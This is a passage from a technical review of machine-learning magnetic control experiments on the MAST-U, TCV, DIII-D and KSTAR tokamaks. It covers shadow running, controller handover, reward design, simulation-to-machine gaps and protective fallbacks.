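The MAST-U team then used the network's matrices to control the plasma. Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) describe four of these discharges in a paper subtitled *Experimental demonstration on MAST Upgrade*. The first, shot 53996, was deliberately undemanding. The new matrices controlled three parameters of a plasma meant to keep a constant shape, and a conventional matrix controlled a fourth. The discharge ran for its full programmed time. The second, shot 54000, followed the requested shape changes until a protection system for wall-mounted probes ended it at 563 ms. The team does not attribute this to the network, because other attempts at the same exhaust geometry that day had hit a similar limit.

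In shot 54002, a harder test, the new matrices controlled six parameters while the plasma became taller and its exhaust leg moved outwards. The plasma completed the requested change, but at about 380 ms it interacted with the "nose", a structure at the entrance to the exhaust chamber, and the team lost control of the shape. The pre-shot simulation had not predicted this. The plasma's position at the nose was not controlled, so it could have drifted while the six controlled parameters stayed close to their targets. A shadow run would probably have missed the problem, because the conventional controller would have taken the plasma along a different path.

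In shot 54168, the team controlled all seven parameters at once, which MAST-U operators normally avoid. The discharge reached its planned end, but the control was noticeably rougher, and the shape departed from its targets at around 0.50 and 0.77 seconds. Near 0.50 seconds, two of the parameters responded to the coils in almost the same way, so correcting them separately required very large currents. The matrix had specified at most 1,000 to 2,000 amperes per centimetre of shape correction in the first shot, but it specified much more during most of the controlled period in this one. The team thinks this may have contributed to the rough control but has not confirmed it.

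Shadow running could have revealed the oversized values in advance. The matrix depends on the plasma state, regardless of which controller produced it, so the values would have appeared in the log if the PCS had calculated the seven-parameter matrix passively during a similar discharge.

On TCV, the unexpected fault involved the machine's protection system. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that converted a desired plasma shape into targets for the coil currents, which conventional loops then followed. The team also programmed an early shutdown for when the central coil was running out of flux to drive the plasma current. The shutdown worked in simulation. In shot 87970, the alarm went off as planned and the current began a controlled descent, but the protection system misclassified the rapid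 fall as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. A shadow run would have logged the alarm and the shutdown request, but the current would not have fallen, so the protection system would not have reacted.

### Accurate predictions and poor control

The same difficulty affects the plasma models used to train some learned controllers. Engineers usually test such a model on recorded discharges, which an earlier controller steered. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Forecasting to Feedback* that the new controller will produce different sequences of states and commands, and that training may lead it to exploit the model's errors. They cite experience on EXL-50U, where one learned model followed a recorded trajectory for 1,314 steps and a controller worked within tolerance inside a learned model. But in shot 10311, the plasma drifted after control passed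 from the PID controller to a learned one at 1.6 seconds.

The team generated four sets of training data in a physics simulator, varying the plasma's physical properties, the target current, both or neither. They trained a model on each set and a controller inside each model, then tested whether each controller could complete six 0.4-second runs in the original simulator.

| Varied in the training data | Model's prediction error | Runs completed | Average share of run reached |
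|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Physical properties | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The model trained on both variations had by far the lowest prediction error, but in its worst run its controller lasted only 43% of the full time, compared with 94% for the controller from the model with varied physical properties. Accuracy on data from another controller is therefore a poor guide to how long a new controller will last. The results don't establish which data set is best, because the team trained only one controller of this kind per model and gave two of the models extra information about the plasma.

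### Predictors are easier to test passively

Passive running is a stronger test for a network that only estimates or predicts. An estimate of the plasma's boundary is equally accurate whether or not a controller uses it, and engineers can check it after the shot against a slower, more accurate calculation. They could check KSTAR's TorbeamNN, a network that estimates where microwave beams heat the plasma, in the same way.

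Grandin and colleagues trained their TCV network on about 10,000 discharges. Running passively, it took about 78 µs per reconstruction, and a smaller version took 20 µs, compared with up to 500 µs for the conventional real-time code. On 14 discharges not used in training, the network's average error in magnetic flux was 1.07 milliwebers, compared with 6.81 for the conventional code, but its magnetic field errors were slightly larger.

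These are good results, but the reference was the full offline version of TCV's reconstruction code, which had also supplied the training data. The network would reproduce any systematic error in that code, and the comparison would not reveal it. The team has used the network's estimates for control only in simulation and is preparing a live test.

Networks that predict instabilities are also easiest to evaluate while nothing acts on their output. Engineers can count how many alarms preceded a real instability, how many were false, and how many instabilities came without warning. Once a controller reduces the heating at every alarm, engineers can no longer tell whether an alarm with no instability after it was false or the controller prevented the instability.

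The outputs of three DIII-D systems that resemble these passive predictors have all influenced actuators. The ELM predictor takes 0.2 ms per prediction, runs every 2 ms and has a median warning time of about 100 ms. It has no actuator of its own, but it sends its output to a separate algorithm that commands actuators, and the team tested the two together in an experiment.

A second system calculates "tearability", the likelihood that a tearing mode (an instability that breaks up the magnetic surfaces confining the plasma) will begin within a set time, and "disruptivity", the equivalent for a disruption. The developers tested both offline before using them for feedback, which is closer to replay than to shadow running. Fu, Kolemen and colleagues describe the feedback in *Machine Learning-Based Real-time Plasma Control on DIII-D*. In one scenario, the PCS varied the beam power to keep tearability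 below a threshold. In another, it switched on microwave heating when tearability exceeded the threshold. High disruptivity triggered a controlled reduction of the plasma current.

The third system detects Alfvén eigenmodes, waves that can expel the fast particles produced by the heating beams. *Initial testing of Alfvén eigenmode feedback control with machine-learning observers on DIII-D* (2024) reports that its networks were highly effective at detecting five types of these waves. It also describes initial feedback tests, in which a proportional rule adjusted the beam power according to the strength of the detected waves.

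In the later version described in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, only two of the network's five outputs reach the controller. The team chose them based on how often each wave occurs and how accurately the network had detected it offline. The other three have no authority over the beams, much like the two position estimates in the early COMPASS-D experiment.

### Complete learned controllers on TCV, DIII-D and KSTAR

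No team appears to have published a shadow run of a complete learned controller on TCV or DIII-D. It is less clear whether anyone has done so on KSTAR. Teams may have done such runs without reporting them, since a passive test with no notable result is easy to leave out of a paper.

The DIII-D control software suggests one reason to skip shadow running. Subbotin and colleagues could switch their controller on in the middle of a discharge, so they tested it at the end of shots, when this would not disturb other scientists' experiments. Controlling the plasma for half a second gave them direct evidence of how it responded, which shadow running could not have provided. The test risked a disruption, which DIII-D can normally survive. On ITER, where a failed test would have far more serious consequences, a shadow run to find wiring, scaling and timing faults first would be much easier to justify.

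## Handing over all the coils at a set time on TCV

The learned controllers on TCV went straight from simulation to full authority. In each discharge, a conventional controller formed the plasma and raised its current, and then the PCS switched every control coil to a neural network at a preset time. Switching controllers mid-discharge adds risks, even when both controllers work well alone.

### What can go wrong at the switch

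A learned controller takes over a plasma that another controller produced. If it was not trained on similar plasmas, its first commands are unreliable. The TCV team therefore started its simulated training runs from plasma states at the planned handover time, reconstructed from earlier TCV discharges.

A small mismatch may do little harm. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) ran a trained policy in simulation with targets outside its training. The test varied the targets rather than the starting plasma, so it's only a rough guide to the handover. Moving the target position down by 2 cm raised the shape error from 0.67 to 0.78 cm, but a 10 cm move raised it to 3.4 cm. At 20 cm the error was 4.9 cm and the policy failed to divert the plasma, which means giving its boundary an X-point that guides the exhaust to a chosen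 part of the wall.

The two controllers may also command different voltages at the moment of the switch. The coil's inductance prevents the current from jumping, but a difference of 100 V on a 10-millihenry coil makes it drift by 100/0.01 = 10,000 amperes per second, or 10 A per millisecond. A fast controller can correct a brief drift of this size, but the plasma moves if the voltage difference lasts.

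The conventional controller can also build up a false correction while it is idle. Edwards and Postlethwaite (1998), in *Anti-windup and bumpless-transfer schemes*, treat windup as a problem of switching between modes as well as of actuators at their limits. Suppose a conventional position controller hands control to a network and gets it back 0.2 seconds later. The network has held the plasma steady, but 5 mm from the conventional controller's target. If the idle integrator kept running, it has stored 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001 m·s. With an integral gain of 10,000 V/(m·s), the returning controller adds an unwarranted 10 V to its command. To remove it, the plasma has to err in the other direction, for instance by 5 mm for another 0.2 seconds. After a one-second control window, the unwarranted voltage would be 50 V.

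### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers call a switch without such a kick a bumpless transfer. The crudest way to get one is to reset the integrator. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe a better method for a controller that waits while a human operator sets the command by hand, and it works equally well when a network is in charge. While the controller is idle, an extra feedback path pulls its output towards the command that the machine actually applies:

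dz/dt = Ki·e + Ka·(u − v)

Here z is the integral term, e the error, u the applied command and v the command the idle controller would have given. In the example, Ki·e is 50 V per second. If the tracking gain Ka is 500 per second, the two terms cancel when v differs from u by 50/500 = 0.1 V, and the integrator reaches this balance within several milliseconds. This reduces the kick from 10 V to 0.1 V. If Ka is too large, measurement noise disturbs the integrator.

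Tracking needs some time to settle. *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC*, a 2021 paper on a compact type of digital controller, also gives a direct method, which calculates the right internal state from the present measurement and the last applied command. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a method for controllers that store several past samples. For a few cycles before the switch, the software sets the target equal to the measurement and writes the applied commands into the controller's memory. If the measurement stays constant during that time and the controller has an integrator, its first command equals the last one before the switch. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses a similar method for two controllers that run in parallel. At the switch, the incoming controller gets the internal state that best matches the most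 recent inputs and outputs.

All of these methods adjust the controller's memory, but the network that took over TCV in the experiments published in 2022 had no memory. Its output depended only on the present measurements and targets, so it could not wind up, but engineers also had no internal state to set so that its first command would match the last conventional one. The two remaining options are to have the PCS blend the commands over a short period, or to start training from the handover so that the policy learns to cope with the effects of its first command. The 2022 team used the second.

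Windup on TCV would therefore have been a concern only when control returned to a conventional controller, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 account describes such a return. In the main 2022 test, the network itself brought the plasma back to its state at handover and then lowered the current.

### All 19 coils in 2022

The network received 92 measurements every 0.1 ms: 34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field, 19 coil currents and the difference between two of those currents. It also received the targets, including 32 points on the desired plasma boundary. It used these inputs to calculate a voltage for each of TCV's 19 control circuits. Two circuits drive the plasma current, 16 shape and position the plasma, and one drives a fast in-vessel coil that acts on the plasma's vertical position. The network replaced the whole hierarchy of conventional control loops and the real-time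 equilibrium reconstruction.

The team does not report an earlier stage in which the network controlled only some of the coils. In training, the network had commanded all the circuits together, with no other controller acting on the plasma. If a conventional controller had kept half of them, each controller would have had to react to the other's corrections, and it would have been hard to tell whether the network had caused a failure.

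A shadow run would have been easier to arrange. *Overview of the TCV digital real time plasma control system* (Galperti, Felici and colleagues, 2021) describes twin control computers that can run code in parallel on the same discharge while only one controls it. Neither of the two campaign papers mentions using them this way.

The team did its preparation in the simulator instead. They measured the delays and noise in TCV's sensors and the delays and offsets in its power supplies, and added them to the simulation. They also randomly varied the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the peaking of its current between training runs. The policy didn't receive these values as inputs, so it had to learn commands that worked for all of them.

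In the main test, the network took over at 0.0872 seconds. It stabilised the plasma current at 110 kA, raised it to 150 kA and stretched the plasma from an elongation of 1.24 to 1.44. It then moved the plasma vertically by 10 cm, diverted it, and reversed these steps. The team considered errors of 5 kA in the current and 2 cm in the shape reasonable. Between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. In the diverted phase, they were 0.28 kA and 0.53 cm.

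Other policies produced more difficult plasmas:

| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Heated, with a shape based on ITER's | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity (the D-shaped cross-section faces the other way) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake (two X-points close together) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The elongated plasma is the most impressive result. Its vertical growth rate exceeded 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected displacement would have grown by about 15% in every control cycle, but the network held the plasma in place. The team calculated the shape errors with an equilibrium reconstruction that typically agrees with camera images of the plasma's edge to within 1 cm. An error of 0.75 cm is therefore a good result, but the real boundary may not have been that close to its target.

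### An unheated run before the heated one

The team took one cautious step in the 2022 campaign by running the same policy with the same targets but no heating before the heated discharge. The network controlled all the coils both times, but it faced a smaller disturbance in the run without heating.

The two discharges were shots 70599 and 70600. Conditions were the same in both until 0.65 seconds, when the neutral beam switched on in shot 70600. This let the team check how repeatable the controller was up to that point, and the two plasmas behaved similarly. Both also showed lasting errors in some quantities, including the elongation. This is only one pair of shots, but their similarity before 0.65 seconds means that a later difference could reasonably be attributed to the heating.

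In simulation, the pressure varied randomly between runs but stayed constant within each one. In the heated part on TCV, the pressure changed while the network was controlling the plasma, as the plasma entered H-mode, a state in which it holds its energy for longer. The network kept control. Training with different pressures had apparently prepared it for a change within a run, which was reasonable to hope for but which the simulations had not established.

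### Stuck power supplies and unwanted forces

TCV's power supplies can get stuck and deliver no current for an extended time if the controller requests too low a voltage when a coil's current is about to change direction. The team found this hard to simulate and avoided it by changing the reward to penalize coil currents near zero. The policy learned to request a high voltage when a current had to cross zero, so the current spent little time near zero.

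The solution depended on someone knowing about the fault beforehand. A shadow run could have revealed the fault only if the operating controller's request had happened to be too low at the right moment.

Letting the network choose among coils caused a different problem. Two circuits drive the plasma current, and engineers normally keep their currents about equal. Without a reward for doing so, the policy tended to use some of the shaping coils to do the work of one of these circuits. It still produced the requested plasma, but the uneven currents put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. For later shots, the team added a reward for keeping the two currents nearly equal.

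Another policy had to maintain only the plasma's position and current, not its shape. It made the plasma round, which removes the vertical instability. With full authority over the coils, a policy determines anything the reward leaves out. A conventional controller has less freedom because an engineer has already decided what each coil does. The policy's behavior can be checked in simulation, but only if someone examines the forces as well as the plasma.

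### Two plasmas at once

The most unusual experiment of the campaign held two separate plasmas, called droplets, one above the other in the same vessel. The network kept both in place for the whole 200 ms control window while raising the current in each. The simulated training runs also lasted 200 ms, so the network never ran on the machine for longer than it had in training.

To prepare for the handover, the team replaced the simulator's starting state with one suited to droplets and varied the initial currents in the two circuits that drive the plasma current. They also left the fast in-vessel coil disconnected because they judged that these plasmas did not need it. The simulation was cruder than for the other experiments, since it gave the droplets no pressure and used an older model of the plasma current meant for steady conditions.

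A shadow run would have been of little use here, because no operating controller was available to hold two droplets while the network ran in shadow. When no existing controller can hold a plasma, a learned controller gets its first real test only when it takes control of the coils. The team thinks conventional methods could probably hold the droplets, but only after a large effort to plan the coil currents, estimate the droplets' positions in real time and tune the feedback.

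### A sharper reward and a worse result

By 2023 the aim had shifted from showing that a network could control TCV to making it accurate. Tracey and colleagues first looked at the reward. It turns each error into a score between 0 and 1, using two values that the designers choose. At the "good" value the score is 1, and at the "bad" value it has dropped to 0.1:

score = 2/(1 + 19^s), where s = (error − good)/(bad − good)

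Errors at or below the good value score 1. The original reward for the plasma's shape had a good value of 5 mm and a bad value of 5 cm, so cutting an error from 3.5 to 1.8 mm did not raise the score. The new version changed these values to 0 and 2.5 cm, so the same improvement raised the score from 0.80 to 0.89.

In simulation, the policies had to hold a plasma of fixed shape and current for one second. Changing the reward reduced the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm, over five training runs for each reward. The team then tested individual policies on TCV, where a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control at 0.45 seconds. They also tested a snowflake policy this way, having sharpened its reward for the positions of the two X-points.

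| Quantity and policy | Simulated error (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, older policy | 0.688 | 1.209 | 1.8 |
| Fixed shape, updated training software | 0.350 | 0.698 | 2.0 |
| Fixed shape, sharper reward | 0.178 | 0.863 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake X-points, older policy | 3.46 | 3.66 | 1.1 |
| Snowflake X-points, sharper reward | 0.27 | 1.74 | 6.4 |

For the fixed shape, the sharper reward halved the error in simulation, but the error on the machine was 24% higher. Each machine result comes from one discharge, and the difference of 0.165 cm is well below the accuracy of the reconstruction, so these results do not show that sharper rewards do harm. But the expected improvement did not appear. Both sharpened policies also had a far larger simulation gap than their predecessors. Once the simulated error is a couple of millimetres, the simulator's inaccuracies are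 likely to matter more than any further improvement in simulation. The team reached a similar conclusion and called for work on the gap instead.

They suggest that the plasma's resistance may explain the fixed-shape result. It was near the edge of the range used in training, and the sharpened policy may have been less robust to it. A more resistive plasma needs the coil currents to change faster to keep its own current going, so over a second the coil currents move further and further from the values used in training. The error started low and grew during the discharge, which fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

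If the hypothesis is right, a shadow run would have revealed half of the problem. The resistance is a property of the plasma, whichever controller is in command, so engineers could have noticed that it was unusual. They could not have seen how the network's corrections would add up over a second. Even giving the network full control for half a second might not have revealed any trouble.

### A substitute for the integrator

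The lasting errors of 2022 are typical of a controller without memory. Åström and Murray explain why an integrator removes them. If a constant error remained, its integral would keep growing and the command would keep changing, so the system would not have settled. A system with an integrator can therefore settle only when the error is zero.

Tracey and colleagues wanted this benefit without giving the network its own memory, because networks with memory are more likely to adapt to peculiarities of the simulator. They gave the policy an extra input, the average error in the plasma current since the start. In simulation, they compared three training runs with this input and three without. The input considerably reduced the lasting error in the current, though shape errors were slightly higher.

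An average is weaker than an integral at removing a persistent error. If the error stays at 1 kA, its average also stays at 1 kA, so the correction to the command doesn't grow and nothing forces the error to zero. But unlike an integral, the average can't wind up, because it never exceeds the largest error so far. It does respond more slowly to new errors over time, and after one second at 10 kHz, a new measurement has a weight of one in ten thousand. The average also has to be reset at the handover, or the policy would respond to errors that another controller made. The team's published TCV results include no comparison with and without this input.

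Another change in the training also needed testing on TCV. The simulator took about two seconds to compute each step, so a simulated discharge of 10,000 steps took around five hours. The team split the discharge into three pieces and trained the policy on them in different copies of the simulator. For a test with the same sequence of manoeuvres as the main 2022 test, this reduced training from about 40 hours to 10. But the coil currents no longer matched where one piece ended and the next began. A policy could have learned to drive the coils too hard, because the currents would reset before reaching their limits. To prevent this, some copies always simulated the full discharge. The policy then ran on TCV in shot 77620, and the team saw no sign of the joins between the pieces.

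### The snowflake lost after 0.58 seconds

In a snowflake plasma, two X-points lie close together and spread the exhaust over more of the wall. In shot 77505, the sharpened policy took over at 0.45 seconds, set up the X-points 34 cm apart and brought them to within 6.7 cm of each other. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically with growing amplitude, and its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points. The plasma disrupted at 1.0278 seconds, 0.5778 seconds after the handover.

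The discharge succeeded by the measure the team had set out to improve, with an X-point error of 1.74 cm compared with 3.66 cm in the equivalent 2022 shot. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 59.7%, but its tabulated errors give 52%.) The error in the overall shape hardly changed, from 1.10 to 1.19 cm. But these averages cover only the time when the network controlled the plasma. They don't reflect the worst thing that happened in the discharge, so they should be reported along with how long the plasma lasted.

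This kind of failure can also happen only in a closed loop. When two X-points have nearly equal magnetic flux, a small change in the coil currents determines which one defines the boundary. The shape then changes abruptly, and the network's response can switch the boundary back. The team describes this sequence but doesn't establish whether the switching caused the oscillation or resulted from it.

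### What would catch a failing controller

The 2022 team penalized a policy heavily in training whenever the simulated plasma reached conditions associated with a disruption, but warned that the resulting controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a machine that can't tolerate disruptions, the team recommended a protective layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. Federico Felici, one of the lead authors, called the work "a kind of proof of principle" in the news article *Nuclear fusion is one step closer with new AI breakthrough*.

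A fallback controller would be hard to add because it would take over from a plasma that is already moving. At the growth rate of the elongated TCV plasma, a displacement quadruples in a millisecond, so if detection and switching took that long, an error of 5 mm would grow to 2 cm. The fallback would have to work from such states and be tested on them. Its integrators would also have to track the network's commands before the switch, or the switch itself would make the coil commands jump. Neither TCV paper reports a test of returning control from the network to a fallback controller in this way.

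### Less authority in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments on TCV have given neural networks less direct control of the coils. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning only before the discharge, to plan the ramp-down. This is the phase in which operators lower the plasma current to end a shot, and many disruptions happen during it. Training on a learned model of the plasma produced a schedule for the current, shape and beam power. The team entered the schedule into the PCS by hand, and conventional control loops followed it. The team argues that this approach suits upcoming machines, where safety is critical, better than a network in real-time control.

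The team still needed trial and error. Shot 81751 disrupted because the vertical instability was very sensitive to small errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall. The conventional loops routinely made such errors, but the training had assumed they would follow the schedule. The team added random gap errors to the training, and later plasmas had similar errors without the same rise in instability. On the last day of experiments, all four ramp-downs brought the current below the goal of 40 kA, including two that started from a current 20% higher than before. The experiment had nine shots, two of which were lost to a fault in older control software, and the team urges caution about the statistics.

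The 2026 experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which a protection system misidentified a planned shutdown as a disruption, again ran a network in real time but limited its authority. The network only set targets for conventional loops, which also controlled the plasma's position and total current. According to the team, this separation leaves room for machine protection between the network and the hardware.

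The handover was also gradual. In shot 87970, the conventional loops followed programmed coil currents until 0.175 s. Over the next 25 ms, the PCS shifted the targets linearly from the programmed values to the network's.

If the two differed by 500 A, the target would move by 20 A per millisecond instead of jumping. The conventional loops keep their own gains throughout, so this kind of blend largely avoids the danger of mixing two feedback controllers.

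The drawback is that the network receives only the desired shape and some estimates of conditions inside the plasma, not the shape error. In a diverted plasma in shot 86708, the boundary was off by about 7 mm overall, and the error looked systematic. The radial position, which had its own feedback loop, was off by only about 1 mm. In a plasma with two X-points at deliberately unequal flux, the network kept the balance between them better than TCV's standard position control, but not as well as a conventional controller with shape feedback.

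Even with the conventional layer in place, early shots developed radial instabilities that appeared to be linked to a model of the currents in the vessel wall, which the software used to calculate coil voltages in advance. The team removed the model and the experiments succeeded, but nobody found the root cause. The team also warns that the radial position loop can push the coil currents in the opposite direction to the network's commands, and recommends limiting how fast those commands can change.

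## Magnetic control on DIII-D: longer windows and fewer backup loops

On TCV, the network took over every control coil in one step. A team from the company Next Step Fusion, the University of California San Diego and General Atomics brought learned magnetic control to DIII-D, a larger machine, and at first kept a conventional loop running for vertical position. The network controlled the plasma for half a second in the first test and three seconds in the next, and the team switched off the conventional loop during the second test.

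### What the network replaced

DIII-D normally uses two loops to control the plasma's shape and position. The shape loop runs 4,000 times a second and uses an equilibrium reconstruction to find the magnetic flux at the X-point and at chosen points on the desired boundary. The flux is the same everywhere on a plasma's boundary, so any difference between these points is an error, which PID controllers correct with 18 shaping coils. The vertical loop runs 20,000 times a second and estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of magnetic readings. The PCS adds the two loops' commands and sends the total to the power supplies.

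Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced the shape loop and its reconstruction with a small network with layers of 132, 256 and 18 units. It reads magnetic sensors and coil currents, and every 250 µs it outputs a number between −10 and +10 for each shaping coil. The number sets how much of the supply voltage passes through the coil's chopper, a fast electronic switch. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a synopsis of the team's first tests, gives a computing time of less than 40 µs per cycle, a small fraction of the time a reconstruction takes.

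The team designed the network to also handle vertical control, but could leave the vertical loop on alongside it. Unlike on TCV, the network did not control the plasma current.

### Borrowing the end of a discharge

The team tested its controllers at the end of shots that served other experiments. By then the host experiment had formed and heated the plasma under the operating controller and collected most of its data. Next Step Fusion calls these tests "piggyback experiments" on its *Publications* page. The MAST-U team used the same word for passive runs, but on DIII-D the network's commands went to the coils, so a bad command could have ended the discharge. Aleksei Zolotarev, the company's chief executive, told NEI Magazine that one challenge was convincing the DIII-D team that the new module was fast and robust enough not to bring down the whole control system.

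Such a test has to use the host's plasma shape, heating and coil wiring. In training, the network always took over when the plasma current was steady and the plasma was already close to the target shape, so the team needed hosts with a suitable shape. The time left at the end of the host's shot also limits the control window.

### Beyond the length of the training runs

The half-second test was shot 201381. The three-second test, shot 201382, ran three times as long as any simulated training run.

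This was a smaller step than it seems. The network has no memory or clock, so its commands don't depend on how long it has been in control. Its training also put little weight on the distant future. A reward lost 10% of its weight for every millisecond of delay, so an error 50 ms ahead counted for only about 0.5% as much as a present one. A longer window does test for drift, however, because over three seconds coil currents and temperatures can move to values that no one-second simulation reached, as may have happened with the fixed-shape policy on TCV.

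In shot 201382, which had extra heating, the plasma's outer edge moved towards the wall while its centre stayed on target. Subbotin and colleagues explain that the plasma's volume increased because its pressure was higher and the network drove about 15% less total current through the shaping coils, presumably compared with the reference discharge.

A cap on the coil currents would not have prevented this, because the currents were too low. A minimum distance between the plasma and the wall would have been a more useful limit, but enforcing it requires measuring the plasma boundary. The network does not provide this measurement, so the conventional reconstruction would have to keep running as a monitor.

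### Two seconds without the vertical loop

According to the 2025 preprint, the team switched off the vertical loop at t = 3 s, counted from the start of the discharge. A later conference paper by Subbotin and colleagues, with the same title as the synopsis, adds that this was one second after the handover. The network therefore took over at about t = 2 s and ran without the loop for about two seconds, until about t = 5 s. Those two seconds are 8,000 control cycles, twice the length of the longest training run.

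A window this long takes up most of the steady phase of a typical DIII-D discharge, so longer tests are hard to fit into the end of another team's shot.

Two seconds is long enough to tell whether a controller is stabilising an elongated plasma. Even at a vertical growth rate of 100 per second, a tenth of what some machines reach, an uncorrected displacement of 0.01 mm would grow to 20 cm in about 0.1 seconds. The team saw no loss of control quality when the loop went off, and the plasma remained under control until the end of the discharge. The comparison is fair because the loop was on and then off within a single discharge.

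The network ran at a fifth of the vertical loop's rate, which may still be fast enough. In the simple delay model used earlier, with a gain of twice the growth rate, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.6 divided by the growth rate. Even at a growth rate of 1,000 per second, this is about 0.6 ms, more than two of the network's cycles. Delays in the sensors and power supplies take up some of that time.

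Leaving the conventional loop on can also make shape control harder. *Some Nonlinear Controls for Nonlinear Processes in the DIII-D Tokamak*, an older paper by Walker, Humphreys and Schuster, explains that the vertical and shape loops share six of the 18 coils, and that the choppers clip commands beyond ±10 V. Suppose a network requests +4 V for one of these shared coils while the vertical loop swings evenly between +15 and −15 V. The totals of +19 and −11 V are clipped to +10 and −10 V, which average zero, so the network's request has no lasting effect. The paper reports that large vertical commands degraded control of the boundary near the shared coils. At the time, the computers were too slow for one controller to handle both vertical and shape control.

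There is still little evidence that the network can work without the backup loop. The team reports only this one discharge with the loop switched off and gives no growth rate for it. Neither paper gives the loop's setting for the second experimental session, which produced the best results.

### Errors that grew with pressure

In the first session, the team also tested controllers on plasmas unlike the ones they had trained for. One had been trained on a reference plasma in L-mode, the ordinary state of confinement, with a normalised beta of 0.37 and an average of 0.9 MW of beam power. In shot 201395, it had to hold an H-mode plasma with a normalised beta of 2.4 and 7.5 MW of beam power. It kept control, even when the beams switched off at t = 5 s and the plasma fell back into L-mode. The errors were larger while the beams were on and disappeared afterwards.

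Over the whole session, errors increased with pressure. When normalised beta was below about 0.6 to 0.7, the boundary and the centre stayed within 2 cm of their targets. When normalised beta was above 2, the errors reached 3 cm for the boundary and 8 cm for the centre. The controller trained on an H-mode reference held the centre in place better at high pressure, which is consistent with the result of shot 201382.

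Higher pressure pushes a plasma's centre outwards, an effect known as the Shafranov shift. The first controllers had little training on this effect because their simulated plasmas had no beam heating. The plasmas started at random temperatures and cooled during each run, so their pressure was high only briefly, at the start of some runs.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat anything outside the range of training conditions as a fault and activate its machine protection. This safeguard would be cautious, but it could end discharges that the network can handle. For example, a strict limit based on the L-mode reference would have stopped shot 201395. The safeguard would also need its own measurement of the pressure, because the network's only inputs are magnetic sensor signals and coil currents.

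### Retraining for the second session

For the second session, the team kept the simulated pressure constant during each training run. They multiplied measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor of up to four, so some plasmas stayed at high pressure throughout. The synopsis by Subbotin and colleagues had proposed more precise models of heating and current drive, but this simpler change removed most of the problem. The new controllers performed about equally well at every pressure tested. Neither changes in beam power nor the injection of fuel pellets visibly moved the centre or the X-point.

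The constant pressure is probably the main reason for the improvement, but other things changed too. The team trained the new controllers on 2,230 starting states from 14 discharges, compared with 119 states from five discharges for the earlier H-mode controller. The team also used a different reference discharge and fewer magnetic sensors. The published tests don't separate the effects of these changes.

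The team collected statistics from 11 discharges with the same target shape and a plasma current of 1 MA. They used only the last 100 ms of network control in each discharge to exclude the disturbance at the handover.

| Quantity | Error in most cases (cm) |
|---|---|
| Average distance of the boundary from its target, second controller | Below 1.2 |
| Centre, horizontal | 0.25 |
| Centre, vertical | 0.5 |
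| X-point, horizontal | 0.4 |
| X-point, vertical | 4 |

The preprint gives 4 cm as the usual vertical error of the X-point, while the conference paper by Subbotin and colleagues describes errors of up to 4 cm. Either way, this error is much larger than the other errors. The average boundary error does not show it because the X-point is only one place on the boundary.

The X-point forms where the plasma's field cancels the coils' field, so a small error in either field can move it noticeably. The team thinks the X-point errors arose because the training did not vary the current distribution near the plasma's edge. The errors cluster around particular values, which suggests a mismatch between the simulator and the machine rather than random noise.

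Operators can often correct a repeatable error by shifting the target before the next shot. They could not do this with these controllers, because each had learned to hold one fixed shape and did not receive the target as an input. To correct the error, they would have had to train a new network, which took just under a day on a cluster with 512 processor threads.

The statistics measure accuracy at the end of the control window, not the worst error during it. Eleven discharges are also too few to establish how often a controller would lose the plasma.

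### One network for each coil wiring

DIII-D doesn't have enough power supplies to drive all 18 shaping coils independently. *Designing, Constructing, and Using Plasma Control System Algorithms on DIII-D* (Hyatt, Humphreys and colleagues, 2014) describes the solution, which is to have many of the coils share an electrical connection, called the VFI bus, where their currents must add up to zero. At least one coil on the bus, the return coil, has no supply of its own and carries whatever current balances the others. Staff rewire a patch panel to change which coils and supplies are connected.

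If three powered coils on the bus carry 3, 2 and −1 kA, the return coil must carry −4 kA. If a controller adds 0.5 kA to the first coil to move the nearby boundary, the return coil's current changes to −4.5 kA. If the return coil is next to the first coil, the effects of the two changes on the boundary partly cancel. If it is on the far side of the plasma, the same command moves the nearby boundary further and distorts the shape elsewhere.

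A network trained for one patch-panel configuration can give the wrong commands for another. Subbotin and colleagues restricted each controller to a single configuration. They trained and tested four controllers on three configurations. The configuration can change from shot to shot, but it usually stays the same for a day of experiments.

Conventional control depends on the wiring too. Hyatt and colleagues note that engineers must recalculate their simulation model after every change to the coil configuration. They also report that several attempts to produce an ITER-shaped plasma, using different return coils and control loops, took many hours of machine time and more or less failed.

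The wiring makes it harder to arrange tests of a learned controller at the end of other experiments' shots. The host experiment chooses the configuration, so the team has to know it about a day in advance or have a suitable network ready. Loading the wrong network would be dangerous, but software could check for this before the handover. The coil currents would also differ from those in the training data, especially in the return coil.

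### Targets that change during a discharge

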